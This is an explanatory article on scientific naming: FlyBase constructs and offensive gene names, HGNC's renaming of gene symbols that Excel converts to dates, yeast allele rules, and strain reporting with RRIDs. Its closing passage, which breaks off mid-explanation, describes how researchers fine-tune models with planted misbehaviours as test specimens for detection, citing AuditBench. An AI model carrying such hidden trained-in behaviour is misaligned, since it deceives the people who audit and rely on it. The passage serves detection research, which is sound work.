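Researchers usually add DNA to a fly by placing it between the ends of a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move from one place in the genome to another. FlyBase describes the result in the form ends{genes=construct-symbol}. One widely used example is P{Scer\GAL4[wB] w[+mW.hs] Ecol\ampR Ecol\ori=GawB}:

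| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P{ } | The DNA lies between the ends of a transposon called the P element |
| Scer\GAL4[wB] | A version of the gene GAL4 from yeast, Saccharomyces cerevisiae |
| w[+mW.hs] | A shortened but working copy of the fly's white gene, with control sequences from a heat shock gene |
| Ecol\ampR | A gene for antibiotic resistance from the bacterium Escherichia coli |
| Ecol\ori | A bacterial sequence that lets the DNA copy itself inside bacteria |
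| =GawB | The short symbol for the whole construct |

The main part is the yeast gene, whose protein can switch on other genes that researchers have added to the fly. The white gene gives the eyes colour, so in a white-eyed stock researchers can see which flies carry the construct. They need the two bacterial parts only while preparing the DNA. The symbol lists the parts in the order they appear in the DNA.

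After defining the construct once, an author can use the short form P{GawB}. This identifies the design but not a particular fly stock, because the same construct can insert at many places in the genome. Researchers therefore add an identifier for each insertion. For example, P{GawB}h[1J3] is an insertion that disrupts the gene h, and h[1J3] is the allele it created. If an insertion causes no visible defect, the preferred identifier is its position on the chromosome, as in P{bw[+L]}60B. A second insertion of a similar construct at 60B would be named P{bw[+L]}60B-2.

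When authors don't name an altered gene they have built, FlyBase names it using the initial of the first author's surname. For instance, Antp[hs.PZ] is a version of the gene Antp under heat shock control, from a paper by Zeng. The Z hints at the allele's source, but much less precisely than a registered laboratory code would, because many authors share an initial.

### Identifiers that survive a merger

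Like the mouse and worm databases, FlyBase gives every gene a permanent identifier. Its gene identifiers begin with FBgn and its allele identifiers with FBal. The identifier for the gene once named dunce is FBgn0000479.

Curators also merged separate records that turned out to describe dunce. The gene extends over about 167,000 DNA letters, and two other genes, Pig1 and Sgs4, lie inside one of its gaps, which is probably why the people and software that first annotated the genome mistook parts of it for separate genes. In April 2000, curators compared DNA sequences and merged one such record, EG:96G10.7, with dunce. Later, in the third release of the genome annotation, they merged five more predicted genes, including CG10791 and CG14267, into one, CG32498.

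FlyBase kept FBgn0000479 as the gene's main identifier and lists five others as secondary identifiers, so someone who finds FBgn0029654 in an old data file can still trace it to the right gene. A search for CG10792 also works, because the gene's 24 synonyms and secondary identifiers include many of the old symbols.

FlyBase promises the same for genes that it splits. But as with WormBase's split genes, the old number may not show which of the new genes an earlier paper was about.

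### The dispute over offensive names

Because FlyBase usually keeps the first published name, it also keeps joking and insulting names from earlier decades. In 2022 the Fly Board, a group of scientists elected to represent fly researchers, set up a committee to look for offensive gene names. In a statement published by FlyBase, the committee reported relatively few names of concern, all of which related, or could seem to relate, to human ethnicity or disability.

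The committee didn't recommend the same treatment for every name:

| Situation | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gene has a clear human counterpart | Name it for the protein's function | dunce becomes Phosphodiesterase 4 |
| It has no clear counterpart, or a complete change would disrupt human gene names too | Choose a name with an obvious link to the old one | Krüppel becomes Kr transcription factor |
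| Nobody has identified the gene's DNA sequence | Use the existing symbol as the name | midget becomes mgt |
| People disagree about whether the name is offensive | Keep it and mention the controversy in the record | Deformed stays |
| The name covers DNA in many species | Refer the question to a broader body | gypsy might become mdg4 |

For dunce, the committee also recommended changing the allele symbol dnc[1] to Pde4[dnc-1], so that the new symbol would remind readers of the old one. Genes like midget are mostly of historical interest, because their mutant stocks no longer exist and nobody mapped the mutations well enough to match them to known genes. Researchers can't name such a gene for its function, but they can at least stop using the offensive word as its full name.

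Gypsy is a transposon that researchers first identified in Drosophila. Wei and colleagues had argued that the name was offensive. Fly researchers can't decide alone whether to change it, because related transposons in many other species have names based on it. A year before the committee began work, the Entomological Society of America dropped the common names "gypsy moth" and "gypsy ant", according to The Wild Hunt's *renaming of moth and ant species reflects a shift* (2021). The society's director said the moth's name was hurtful to the Romani people. That change was easier in one respect, because scientists could keep using the moth's formal name, Lymantria dispar.

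The committee also wanted researchers who objected to an official name to feel free to use another in talks and papers, as long as they made clear which gene they meant. It left the Fly Board with a standing committee to advise FlyBase on later cases.

### What FlyBase has changed

FlyBase has renamed both dunce and Krüppel. In its June 2026 release, dunce is Phosphodiesterase 4, or Pde4. According to the gene's record, the new name reflects the gene's similarity to the human gene and removes a possible association with mental disability. FlyBase's *Allele* record for Pde4[dnc-1] (2026) lists dnc[1] as a synonym, as the committee had advised. In the same record, rut[1], an allele of another learning gene, rutabaga, appears as Adcy1[rut-1].

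The gene Krüppel, whose name is German for "cripple", is now called Kr transcription factor, but its symbol is still Kr. FlyBase has extended the change to a related gene, Kruppel homolog 1. FlyBase's *Gene* record for Kr-h1 (2026) gives the new name as "Kr transcription factor homolog 1", though the summary further down still begins with the old name.

FlyBase's curators are keeping "gypsy" as an official transposon name while others try to change it across all eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In the *Natural Transposon* record for gypsy4 (2026), the curators note that many people consider the word pejorative and suggest "mdg4-4" to anyone who wants to avoid it. FlyBase (2026) likewise suggests "mdg4-twin" for the transposon gtwin, short for "gypsy-twin".

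The main argument for these changes is that an official name looks like an endorsement by FlyBase or fly researchers, which the committee wanted to avoid. FlyBase requires new names to be inoffensive, and it would be odd to enforce this for a new gene while displaying "dunce" at the top of an old gene's page. A functional name can also be more informative. A geneticist who studies humans can tell from Pde4 that the fly gene encodes a familiar type of enzyme. "Dunce" was never a complete description, since in some experiments the mutants learn almost normally but forget quickly. Many of the females are also sterile, and an older synonym for the gene is fs(1)M42, where fs stands for "female sterile".

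The argument against renaming a gene is that it divides the literature. FlyBase lists 594 references for Pde4, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use dnc or dunce, though some may have been written before the change. The gene also has 75 classical and insertion alleles, whose full symbols all depend on the gene's symbol. Even the record for Pde4[dnc-1] uses dnc[1] in most of its descriptions of the mutant. A student who learns the new name will still need the old one to read the experiments that made the gene famous.

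The case for renaming seems stronger for dunce. Readers gain a useful description, and they can still find the older papers through the identifier, the synonyms and the "dnc" in the allele symbols. Renaming Krüppel helps less. "Kr transcription factor" adds some information about the protein, but anyone who asks what Kr stands for will still get the old word. Because the symbol stays the same, though, the change causes very little confusion. The committee's graded approach makes sense because the benefit and the disruption vary so much from gene to gene.

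### Paying for the curators

FlyBase's naming system depends on people who read new papers, record the names used in them and choose between competing ones. A single grant has paid for much of this work for most of FlyBase's history. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reports that the US National Human Genome Research Institute had funded FlyBase through Harvard University since 1992. In April 2024 the institute renewed the grant until January 2029. In May 2025 the US government cancelled it as part of a cut of more than $2 billion in federal funding to Harvard.

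In a letter to fly researchers, FlyBase said the grant was worth more than $2 million a year. The grant had also supported teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge, so they lost their funding too. Harvard paid its eight FlyBase staff, four of them part-time, for a few months and then laid them all off. The Cambridge team got enough money from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and its own university to last one to two years. The Indiana team had enough for one year.

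FlyBase asked laboratories for donations. When The Transmitter reported on the appeal, the US teams had raised about $150,000, less than the lost grant had provided in a month. With the money raised in England, this was enough to support the remaining staff for at least another year.

In March 2026, FlyBase (2026) announced that its US teams had their federal funding back. But the funder had ended the subaward to Cambridge, whose team does essential curation. That team now asks fly laboratories to contribute every year. Without these contributions, FlyBase warns, the database will become "frozen in its current state" and less and less useful. FlyBase was still publishing new releases in June 2026.

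A frozen database would still resolve the names already in it, so someone who searched for dnc would find Pde4. But nobody would add names from new papers, check which of two names had appeared first, or notice that two laboratories had published different alleles under the same symbol. Duplicate symbols would be a worse problem for flies than for worms, whose alleles have laboratory codes.

FlyBase hopes to finish moving into the Alliance of Genome Resources by 2028, alongside the mouse and worm databases. The teams could then share some of the cost of running separate websites but would still need curators who know each organism's names. The Alliance's funding also comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute, so FlyBase would still depend on that institute after the move.

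## Human genes: symbols changed because spreadsheets misread them

Fly geneticists can publish a gene name and leave any conflict to FlyBase, but researchers who find a new human gene should ask the HUGO (Human Genome Organisation) Gene Nomenclature Committee, or HGNC, before they publish a name. In 2019 the committee changed 27 gene symbols because Microsoft Excel kept turning them into dates.

### What the committee approves

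*Genenames.org* (Seal, Braschi and colleagues, 2025) reports 44,476 named human genes as of September 2025. About 19,300 encode proteins. Most of the others either encode functional RNAs or are pseudogenes, which resemble working genes but cannot produce a working protein.

Each gene gets a unique symbol, a longer descriptive name and a numeric identifier called an HGNC ID, such as HGNC:1097 for BRAF. The ID is attached to the gene's DNA sequence, so it changes only if curators merge the gene with another or split it. When the committee renamed C20orf27 as ADISSP, the gene remained HGNC:15873. The old symbol was a placeholder, like the fly's CG numbers, and gave only the chromosome and a number in a series.

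The committee doesn't name alleles. Geneticists describe human variants in a separate notation, the one that the mouse database uses for exact DNA changes.

Publishing a name first doesn't give it priority. One group published a gene as MP31, for "micropeptide of 31 amino acids", but the committee doesn't accept names that mention a protein's length. It approved MLDHR instead, for "mitochondrial lactate dehydrogenase regulator". It also changed a published symbol, DAGAR, to DAGARR to make the gene easier to find in literature searches. The committee can't force anyone to use its symbols. According to HGNC's *Frequently asked questions*, some journals require them, but it accepts that not everyone will use them consistently.

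For decades, the committee was willing to change a symbol when researchers learned more about a gene and most of those working on it agreed. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues explain in *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* (2020) that such changes have much wider effects now that doctors use gene symbols too. Nobody can tell every doctor, patient and charity about a new symbol. The committee therefore puts stability first, especially for genes linked to disease.

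By September 2025, the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee had marked 3,581 genes as "stable", meaning that curators don't expect to change their symbols again. Before marking a gene, curators check whether its symbol is misleading or offensive, how often papers use it, and whether it causes problems in searches or data files. They can still update the descriptive name to reflect new findings. For example, EP300 kept its symbol when its name changed from "E1A binding protein p300" to "EP300 lysine acetyltransferase".

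The committee also works with its mouse and rat counterparts so that matching genes share a symbol. Eppig, Blake and colleagues (2014) report in *The Mouse Genome Database (MGD)* that the three groups assign symbols jointly. For example, the symbols for the human gene UBE3A and the mouse gene Ube3a differ only in capitalization.

Agreeing on a shared symbol can take a lot of work. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) describes a gene whose official symbol was FRAP1, although almost everyone called it mTOR, for "mammalian target of rapamycin". Chickens and zebrafish also have the gene, so "mammalian" didn't fit. In 2009 the human and mouse committees contacted 115 researchers, and after long discussions most of them agreed on MTOR, with the M now standing for "mechanistic".

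### How a gene becomes a date

SEPT2 was the symbol for the gene septin 2, and MARCH1 for membrane associated ring-CH-type finger 1. Excel automatically assigns a data type to what a user enters, and by default it treats these symbols as the dates 2 September and 1 March.

The damage usually happens when someone opens a text file with a long list of genes. Excel replaces SEPT2 with a date in the current year and displays it as "2-Sep". It stores the date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so a SEPT2 entered in 2006 becomes 38962, and one entered a year later becomes 39327. Changing the cell's format to text shows this number but doesn't restore the original symbol, which is lost once the user saves the file.

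Excel also misreads some database identifiers. It turns 2310009E13, an identifier from the Japanese institute RIKEN, into 2.31E+19 because it reads the E as "times ten to the power of". An HGNC ID such as HGNC:1097 is safer because it doesn't look like a number or a date.

Users can prevent the conversion by formatting a column as text before entering data. But as The Verge pointed out in 2020, a CSV file, a common plain-text format for tables, doesn't save that formatting. A researcher can therefore send a colleague a correct file, and Excel converts the gene symbols when the colleague opens it.

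### How many papers have damaged gene lists

Researchers first described the problem in 2004. To find out how common it was, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta screened 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015 (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016). Their software treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene symbols. It then searched the whole column for dates and for numbers like 2.31E+19.

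The software found gene lists in 3,597 papers. The team opened every suspect file and confirmed errors in 704 of those papers, or 19.6%, counting any paper with even one damaged symbol. The 987 damaged files contained 23,861 converted symbols, an average of about 24 each. In most of these files, a reader could work out the affected genes from other columns, but 166 had no other identifying information.

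The study got a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected to find fewer errors in later papers. For *Gene name errors* (2021), they screened 166,139 open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel files. Of these, 3,436 (30.9%) had errors. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33% and showed no sign of falling after 2016.

The figure was higher partly because the new software also looked for five-digit numbers, which the earlier study had missed. About 16% of a sample of damaged files had this error. Without it, the rate would have been roughly 26%. The wider range of journals probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, so the higher figure doesn't mean that researchers had become more careless. Errors were also more common in prestigious journals, affecting 39 of 74 papers in Cell. The team's simplest explanation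 is that papers in these journals come with more and longer gene lists.

Some conversions depend on the language of the user's computer. AGO2 became August in a few files, probably because "agosto" is August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. MEI1 became May, which is "mei" in Dutch. In one file, jun-1 apparently became 31 May, as if the spreadsheet had subtracted a day from 1 June.

The programs also changed between the two studies. In 2016, LibreOffice converted gene symbols and Google Sheets didn't, but by 2021 the reverse was true. A researcher who had switched to Google Sheets on the advice of the first study would have run into the problem again.

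These errors are in supplementary files, which other researchers often reuse. A gene whose symbol has turned into a date will drop out of their analysis unless they notice and repair it. Some scientists have argued that the errors rarely affect the original paper's conclusions, which may well be true because they are not in the paper's main text.

### Renaming the genes

The HGNC had known about the problem for years and at first tried to teach people how to change their Excel settings. HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020) recalls that the committee could not reach everyone who listed genes in Excel. The committee then learned from a project on genetic medicine how large the problem was in clinical settings. Researchers who worked on the genes had mixed reactions to new symbols, and the committee went ahead after several rounds of communication.

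| Old symbol | What Excel displays | New symbol |
|---|---|---|
| SEPT2 | 2-Sep | SEPTIN2 |
| MARCH1 | 1-Mar | MARCHF1 |
| MARC1 | 1-Mar | MTARC1 |
| DEC1 | 1-Dec | DELEC1 |

MARCH1 and MARC1 became the same date, so nobody could tell from the damaged cell which gene it had contained.

In August 2020, the committee published new guidelines, by Bruford and colleagues, that let it change symbols that cause problems with "data handling and retrieval", despite its general policy of keeping symbols stable. These include symbols that are common words. WARS and CARS, for example, became WARS1 and CARS1 so that a search for either gene wouldn't return pages about wars or cars. The committee keeps the old symbols on record.

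The new symbols prevent errors only in files that use them. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing damaged gene lists, examined files that several journals had published in June 2022. Of 81 files with gene symbols, 28 (34.6%) contained date errors. The sample was small and came from an online dashboard that tracks such errors, so the true rate may have been lower. The tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. The other six contained 1 March or 2 March, which could have stood for either a MARC or a MARCH gene.

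Old errors also spread when people reuse data. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for biological risks, used a gene table of 27,960 rows and had to discard 18 symbols that Excel had turned into dates. Simply deleting every entry that contained "DEC" would also have removed DECR1, a real gene.

Renaming also causes confusion, because databases and papers keep using old symbols. *PhenotypeToGeneDownloaderR* (2026) collected 100,175 valid gene symbols from databases for 13 traits and diseases, and 4.9% of them were outdated or alternative names. Only a few of these can have come from the Excel changes, but each renaming adds to the number of outdated symbols.

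### Why the genes changed before Excel did

When the guidelines came out, some people asked why geneticists should rename genes to suit a spreadsheet program. The symbols were correct, and the program was corrupting them. Renaming genes for one program also seems to invite more renaming whenever another program causes trouble.

Elspeth Bruford, the HGNC's coordinator, told The Verge that gene lists were a small part of what people used Excel for, so Microsoft had little incentive to change a feature that many other users relied on. She also thought it made no sense to wait for an update that might never come when geneticists could solve the problem themselves.

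In July 2022 Microsoft gave some Excel users a way to turn off automatic conversions, but its *Control data conversions in Excel* listed the option for dates as "planned but not yet available". In October 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced that all users with a recent version could now turn off date conversion too. The setting doesn't work while a macro (an automated sequence of commands) is running. Several users complained below the announcement that Excel still converted their data with conversions turned off, though they may have had different problems.

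The committee's decision to rename the genes still looks right, even though Excel now has a setting to turn off date conversion. Excel still converts symbols to dates unless each user changes that setting, and the HGNC had already found that it couldn't teach every user to change a setting. SEPTIN2 is safe even if the user has never heard of the problem. The change was also small, affecting 27 of more than 44,000 symbols.

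Still, the objection has some force, because renaming genes can't prevent every conversion. AGO2 is safe in English-language spreadsheets but can become a date in Italian ones, and avoiding the month names of every language would rule out many good symbols. The changes also don't protect most other species. Mouse and rat geneticists changed their symbols too, but Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names across 104 groups of organisms that Excel would still turn into dates.

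### Fission yeast names that software can read

Researchers who study the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* had a different problem with software. Their papers often use dozens of engineered strains, and they wanted a database showing which papers had used which alleles. But *Revised fission yeast gene and allele nomenclature guidelines for machine readability* (2023) reports that published strain lists were too inconsistent for a program to read. The naming rules dated from 1987, so Lera-Ramírez, Bähler and colleagues rewrote them with the agreement of a wide range of yeast researchers.

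One change was to drop superscripts, which the yeast database can't store. An allele once printed as cdc2-5[ts] is now cdc2-5ts. Worm geneticists have avoided superscripts since 1979.

Some old names were also ambiguous. Suppose researchers take the gene ase1, attach the code for a fluorescent protein called GFP, and insert the result where the gene ura4 normally is. Under the 1987 rules, they would write ura4::ase1-GFP, which doesn't show whether the yeast still has a working ura4 gene. The new rules give the two possibilities different names:

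| Before | After | What happened to ura4 |
|---|---|---|
| ura4::ase1-GFP | ura4+::ase1-GFP | The normal gene is still there |
| ura4::ase1-GFP | ura4Δ::ase1-GFP | The inserted DNA replaced it |

In the new names, the part before the double colon shows where the insertion is and the state of the gene there. A hyphen joins parts that work together, such as a gene and its fluorescent tag, and a single colon separates parts that are only next to each other. The hyphen has to be the ordinary one on a keyboard, because a minus sign looks the same but is a different character to a program. As in fly genotypes, names can't contain spaces.

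Lera-Ramírez and colleagues also published search patterns that programs can use to recognize many kinds of allele name, so mistakes can be caught automatically. For example, the name ase1-P114A means that the amino acid alanine (A) has replaced proline (P) at position 114 of the protein. If the normal protein has no proline there, the name must be wrong.

Amino acid positions in allele names can be ambiguous, as in the mouse allele Tyk2[E775K]. The yeast rules therefore specify a default version of the protein and require a number for any other version, as in zas1.2-R89A.

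An allele can have more than one correct name that software can read. For example, ase1(1-113) and ase1Δ(114-731) both describe a shortened protein that keeps its first 113 amino acids. The first name lists the part that remains, and the second lists the part that is missing. The rules recommend the second form, but a database has to treat the two as equivalent. Full names can also become very long, so authors may use a short one, such as rap1-32E for an allele with 32 changed amino acids, if they give the complete description elsewhere in the paper.

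Common software altered both SEPT2 and the superscript "ts", though readers had no trouble with either. A name has to stay intact in the tools that handle it, including tools its inventors don't use. A naming committee could check for many such problems by opening a list of proposed names in several spreadsheet programs, saving it as plain text and opening it again. The yeast rules ask authors not to publish strain lists as PDFs, because programs have particular difficulty reading hyphens and Greek letters in that format.

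## Whether published papers identify the animals they used

Naming rules help readers only if authors follow them. A mouse may have a unique official name, but a paper that calls it a "nude mouse" or "C57BL/6" leaves the reader to guess which strain or substrain it was. Since 2013, several groups have measured how often papers omit such details and whether pressure from journals and stock centres makes a difference.

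### A survey of 238 papers

Vasilevsky, Brush and colleagues (2013), in *On the reproducibility of science*, checked 238 articles from 84 journals. For most journals, they took the first five papers returned by a database search on one day in January 2013. They added 86 papers that curators at the zebrafish database were already reading and 17 from one neuroscience laboratory. They looked for mentions of organisms, antibodies, cell lines, DNA constructs and knockdown reagents, which reduce a gene's activity.

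The curators counted a resource as identifiable if another researcher could obtain or re-create it using the paper and any earlier papers, databases or catalogues it led to. An ordinary strain needed an unambiguous name or number and a source. A genetically modified animal needed its genetic background, breeding and exact alteration, as far as these were known. The test was lenient in one respect, because the curators followed references back as far as necessary and most readers would give up sooner.

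Only 54% of the 1,703 resources passed. (The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share that failed, as the counts in the results show.) Of the 428 organisms, 77% passed, compared with 44% of antibodies, 43% of cell lines and 25% of DNA constructs. 83% of knockdown reagents passed, probably because their short sequences fit easily into a methods section.

87% of zebrafish, 80% of flies, 67% of mice and 60% of rats were identifiable. All five yeast strains were too, but they came from one paper. The article lists three percentages (58%, 33% and 0%) for worms and frogs, so the worm figure is uncertain, though it was at most 58%.

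The details missing from papers were often recorded in the laboratory's notes. The 17 papers from Nathan Urban's neuroscience laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University included enough detail to identify 47% of the organisms. All of them could be identified using the laboratory's internal notes.

### Whether naming systems explain the differences

The ranking doesn't follow the strictness of the naming rules. Worms scored lower than flies, although worm names contain laboratory codes and fly allele symbols don't. Mouse names contain the most information, but a third of the mice were still unidentifiable.

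But the comparison is too weak to show that naming systems don't matter. Staff at the zebrafish database chose and judged many of the zebrafish papers, and a fly specialist judged the flies. Researchers also use different kinds of animals, and some kinds are easier to identify. Across all species, 83% of transgenic organisms were identifiable, compared with 46% of unmodified strains, so a field that mostly uses unmodified animals will tend to score badly under any naming system. Vasilevsky and colleagues offer this as a likely reason that only 30 of the 62 organisms in neuroscience papers were identifiable.

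Curators' work partly explains the higher scores. More than half of the transgenic strains were already in a species database because an earlier paper had used them. Of the organisms in no such database, 60% were identifiable.

A more recent count suggests that authors still leave out details of ordinary strains. *Behavioral assessment of neuropsychiatric outcomes in rodent stroke models*, a 2025 review, found that 33 of 60 papers using C57BL/6 mice named the substrain. Readers of the other 27 can't safely assume that the mice belonged to the most common substrain. *Parallel universes of Black Six biology* describes a test of 79 randomly chosen gene-targeted strains at the Jackson Laboratory. Of these, 53 had the Nnt mutation typical of C57BL/6J in both copies of the gene, seven had it in one copy, and 19 lacked it.

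### Nude mice and hairless mice

John Sundberg, a pathologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told Mallapaty about a researcher who called, unhappy with some nude mice. Nude mice lack T cells, which help the immune system attack foreign tissue, so they should accept transplants, but the caller's mice had rejected every one. Whoever placed the order had asked for hairless mice, which are cheaper and have only a mild T cell abnormality.

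Nude and hairless mice are both nearly bald, and in ordinary English the two names mean almost the same thing. The official allele symbols, Foxn1[nu] and Hr[hr], are much harder to confuse because they refer to different genes. This is a single anecdote about an order, but someone trying to repeat an experiment from a paper that gives only a nickname could easily make the same mistake.

Even a correct nickname can fail to identify the strain. *A mouse by any other name*, a guide from the supplier Taconic Biosciences, says that authors sometimes write only that they used "nude" or "scid" mice, although both mutations are available on many genetic backgrounds. All scid mice lack T cells and B cells, but those on the NOD background have further immune defects. Human tumour cells that grow in NOD scid mice may therefore fail to grow in scid mice on another background.

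### Research Resource Identifiers

In 2012, editors of 25 journals met at a neuroscience conference to discuss the problem. Bandrowski (2022) writes in *A decade of GigaScience* that they could hardly believe how little information authors were giving. The scheme that followed asks authors to add a Research Resource Identifier (RRID) for each important resource.

An RRID consists of the letters "RRID:" and an accession number issued by the database or stock centre responsible for that kind of resource. For example, RRID:ZIRC_ZL1 is the zebrafish line AB at the Zebrafish International Resource Center. The SciCrunch website collects RRIDs so that authors can search for all their resources in one place and copy a ready-made citation.

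Authors put the RRID next to the strain's name in the methods section. Perry and Smith give the example of a mouse strain named STOCK Lipa[tm1a(EUCOMM)Hmgu]/Biat, whose RRID is RRID:IMSR_EM:10306. The RRID doesn't replace the name, but it is easier for software to find. Bandrowski, Brush and colleagues (2015), in *The Resource Identification Initiative*, note that the superscripts and special characters in official strain names cause trouble for most search engines.

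An RRID has to refer to the animal, not just to its mutation. In the first 100 papers with RRIDs, seven of the 55 organism RRIDs were wrong. All seven were for mice, and each identified a gene or allele instead of the animal. Even a correct RRID covers only the stock as the supplier holds it. If a laboratory has bred the mice for ten years since buying them, the authors need to report that separately.

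### Before and after journals asked

In a pilot that started in February 2014, more than 25 journals asked authors for Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs). Authors could refuse without affecting their chances of publication. Bandrowski and colleagues found that 50–60% of resources were identifiable in papers the same journals published before the pilot, compared with 80–90% in the first 100 papers with RRIDs.

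This probably overstates the effect of asking. The later sample contained only papers whose authors had supplied at least one RRID, and those authors may already have been unusually careful. Most of the identifiers also came from two journals. Still, 84 of the 139 organisms in these papers had no RRID, so many must have been identifiable from other details. Asking for an RRID may also prompt authors to check the name and the supplier.

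RRIDs had appeared in 312 papers by March 2015 and in more than 5,000 by 2017, according to *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*. In 2022, Bandrowski, who runs the RRID project, counted 29,510 RRIDs for organisms in 8,345 papers, and about ten times as many for antibodies.

The most recent large measurement is by Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues (2025), in *Do organisms need an impact factor?* Several of them work for SciCrunch or for the stock centres they studied. They read 3,208 papers that mentioned one of five US university-based centres. They counted an animal or antibody as findable if the paper gave its RRID, catalogue number or full name, but not if it gave only a nickname.

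| Centre | Findable in early papers | Findable in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant mice | 59% of 81 (2011–2013) | 88% of 1,325 |
| Zebrafish | 33% of 36 (2011–2013) | 75% of 228 |
| Xenopus frogs | 25% of 12 (2014–2016) | 58% of 67 |
| Axolotl salamanders | 0% of 37 (2012–2014) | 35% of 65 |
| Antibodies for primate research | 49% of 79 (2011–2013) | 61% of 247 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the four animal centres but not for the antibodies. RRIDs can't explain all of the improvement. The zebrafish centre ran no sustained campaign for them and didn't display them on its website, yet its figure rose by more than the mouse centre's. Zebrafish researchers had been using permanent database numbers since 1996.

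These figures also give some support to the idea that naming systems matter. Salamander geneticists have no naming authority, and their papers had the lowest share of findable animals. But salamander researchers are a small group who may recognize one another's nicknames for animals, so they have less reason to write for strangers.

All these percentages exclude papers that never mention a stock centre. Piekniewska and colleagues found about 400,000 papers on zebrafish but only 527 that mentioned the main US centre. Some of the other papers will be about fish from elsewhere, but others probably just leave out the source.

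### Journals, reviewers, curators and software

Written instructions from journals do little by themselves to make resources identifiable. In the 2013 survey, 45% of resources were identifiable in journals with strict reporting rules, 61% in those with moderate rules and 55% in those with loose rules. Only five journals had strict rules, so the low figure may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the rules helped.

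In the RRID pilot, fewer than 1% of authors took part when a journal only changed its instructions. Letters to authors raised participation to between 1% and about 25%, depending on the journal. At the Journal of Comparative Neurology, whose staff helped authors directly, it was over 90%. A required table can also work, because an empty cell is much easier to notice than a detail missing from a long paragraph. *Automatic detection and extraction of key resources from tables in biomedical papers* reports that 10–30% of antibodies were identifiable before the journal Cell introduced a table of key resources, and more than 95% afterwards.

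Piekniewska and colleagues count more than 1,000 journals that allow RRIDs but only about 100 that actively enforce them. They think stock centres have more influence than journals, because researchers who used the primate antibodies kept using nicknames at about the same rate until the centre registered its products and began its own campaign in 2020. The evidence for this is limited, since the later improvement was not statistically significant.

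Reviewers who know the naming rules can catch a bad name before publication. Sundberg finds errors in almost every paper he reviews, and the Jackson Laboratory checks the names in its staff's papers before publication. But Pavlovic, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Better understanding of laboratory animal genetics will improve reproducibility*, argue that reviewers and editors often lack the expertise to judge how authors describe their animals, and recommend a checklist.

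After publication, curators can correct the database record but not the paper. Mouse Genome Informatics links the nicknames in papers to official symbols. This takes time and depends on authors remembering what they used. Over two months, curators at the zebrafish database had to contact 29% of authors to record their resources properly. When Piekniewska and colleagues wrote to 40 authors who had used nicknames, about half supplied the missing information. The others didn't reply or explained that the person who knew had left the laboratory. One author's mice descended from animals that a neighbouring laboratory had bought more than ten years earlier.

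Official names also benefit authors themselves, because they make papers easier for software to find. WormBase uses text-mining as well as curators to find properly named genes, alleles and strains in papers, and tells authors that official names make their data discoverable. A paper that uses a private nickname is more likely to be missed. Piekniewska and colleagues estimate that recording an RRID takes one to ten seconds, while a catalogue number takes a minute and a nickname takes three minutes, often without success.

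A third of the RRIDs in the pilot had formatting errors, mostly an extra space after the colon, although the lookup service could still read them. In two cases, typesetters deleted the RRIDs from papers that had already appeared online with them.

None of these checks can show that the animal matches its name. *Improving laboratory animal genetic reporting* (Teboul, Amos-Landgraf and colleagues, 2024) cites a preliminary analysis of 230 mouse lines at one repository, in which about 40% did not match their names. Many had DNA from an extra background or had not been backcrossed enough. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a comparison of published descriptions of 27 animal models with the records of the institute that made them. Nine descriptions had minor inaccuracies and three had major discrepancies. To catch such errors, someone has to test the animals' DNA or consult the production records.

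### Whether formal names are too long to use

Researchers can reasonably object that full strain names are too long to repeat in every sentence. A mouse widely used to study Alzheimer's disease is named B6SJL-Tg(APPSwFlLon,-PSEN1\*M146L\*L286V)6799Vas/Mmjax, but almost everyone calls it 5xFAD.

Under the mouse committee's rules, authors need to give the full name only once. In their guidelines, Teboul and colleagues ask for both the shorthand used in the article and the official name, with an RRID where one exists. A paper that uses two strains with similar nicknames needs a distinct abbreviation for each.

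The length of the names seems to affect what authors write. Of 2,144 citations of animals from the mutant mouse centre, 40% gave a catalogue number, 32% an RRID and only 11% the full name without either number. The remaining 18% gave just a nickname. One paper in the study used a full name and a nickname in the same sentence, identifying one parent of a cross as B6.129-Gt(ROSA)26Sor[tm1(cre/ERT2)Tyj]/J and the other only as "Spry2f/f".

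## How deliberately misaligned AI models are named today

Researchers who train AI models to misbehave make up their own names for them. No committee approves the names, and no curator links nicknames to official ones. Many of these models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets. Someone who finds one there has its name, its files and a description called the model card, which can be thorough or nearly empty.

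### How researchers make a specimen

Researchers know which misbehaviour they trained into a model organism of misalignment, or specimen, so they can check whether a detection method finds that misbehaviour. Sometimes they use a harmless oddity in place of a serious fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

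Researchers start with a base model, which can usually already hold a conversation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set in earlier training. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples they have prepared.

Quite different training examples can produce the same behaviour. For each behaviour in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. A third option, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer one of two answers to the same question.

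Fine-tuning can change every weight, but many researchers use a cheaper method called LoRA, which stores the changes in a separate file, the adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a matrix B with only r columns and a matrix A with only r rows, and (apart from a scaling factor) the new weights are

W + BA.

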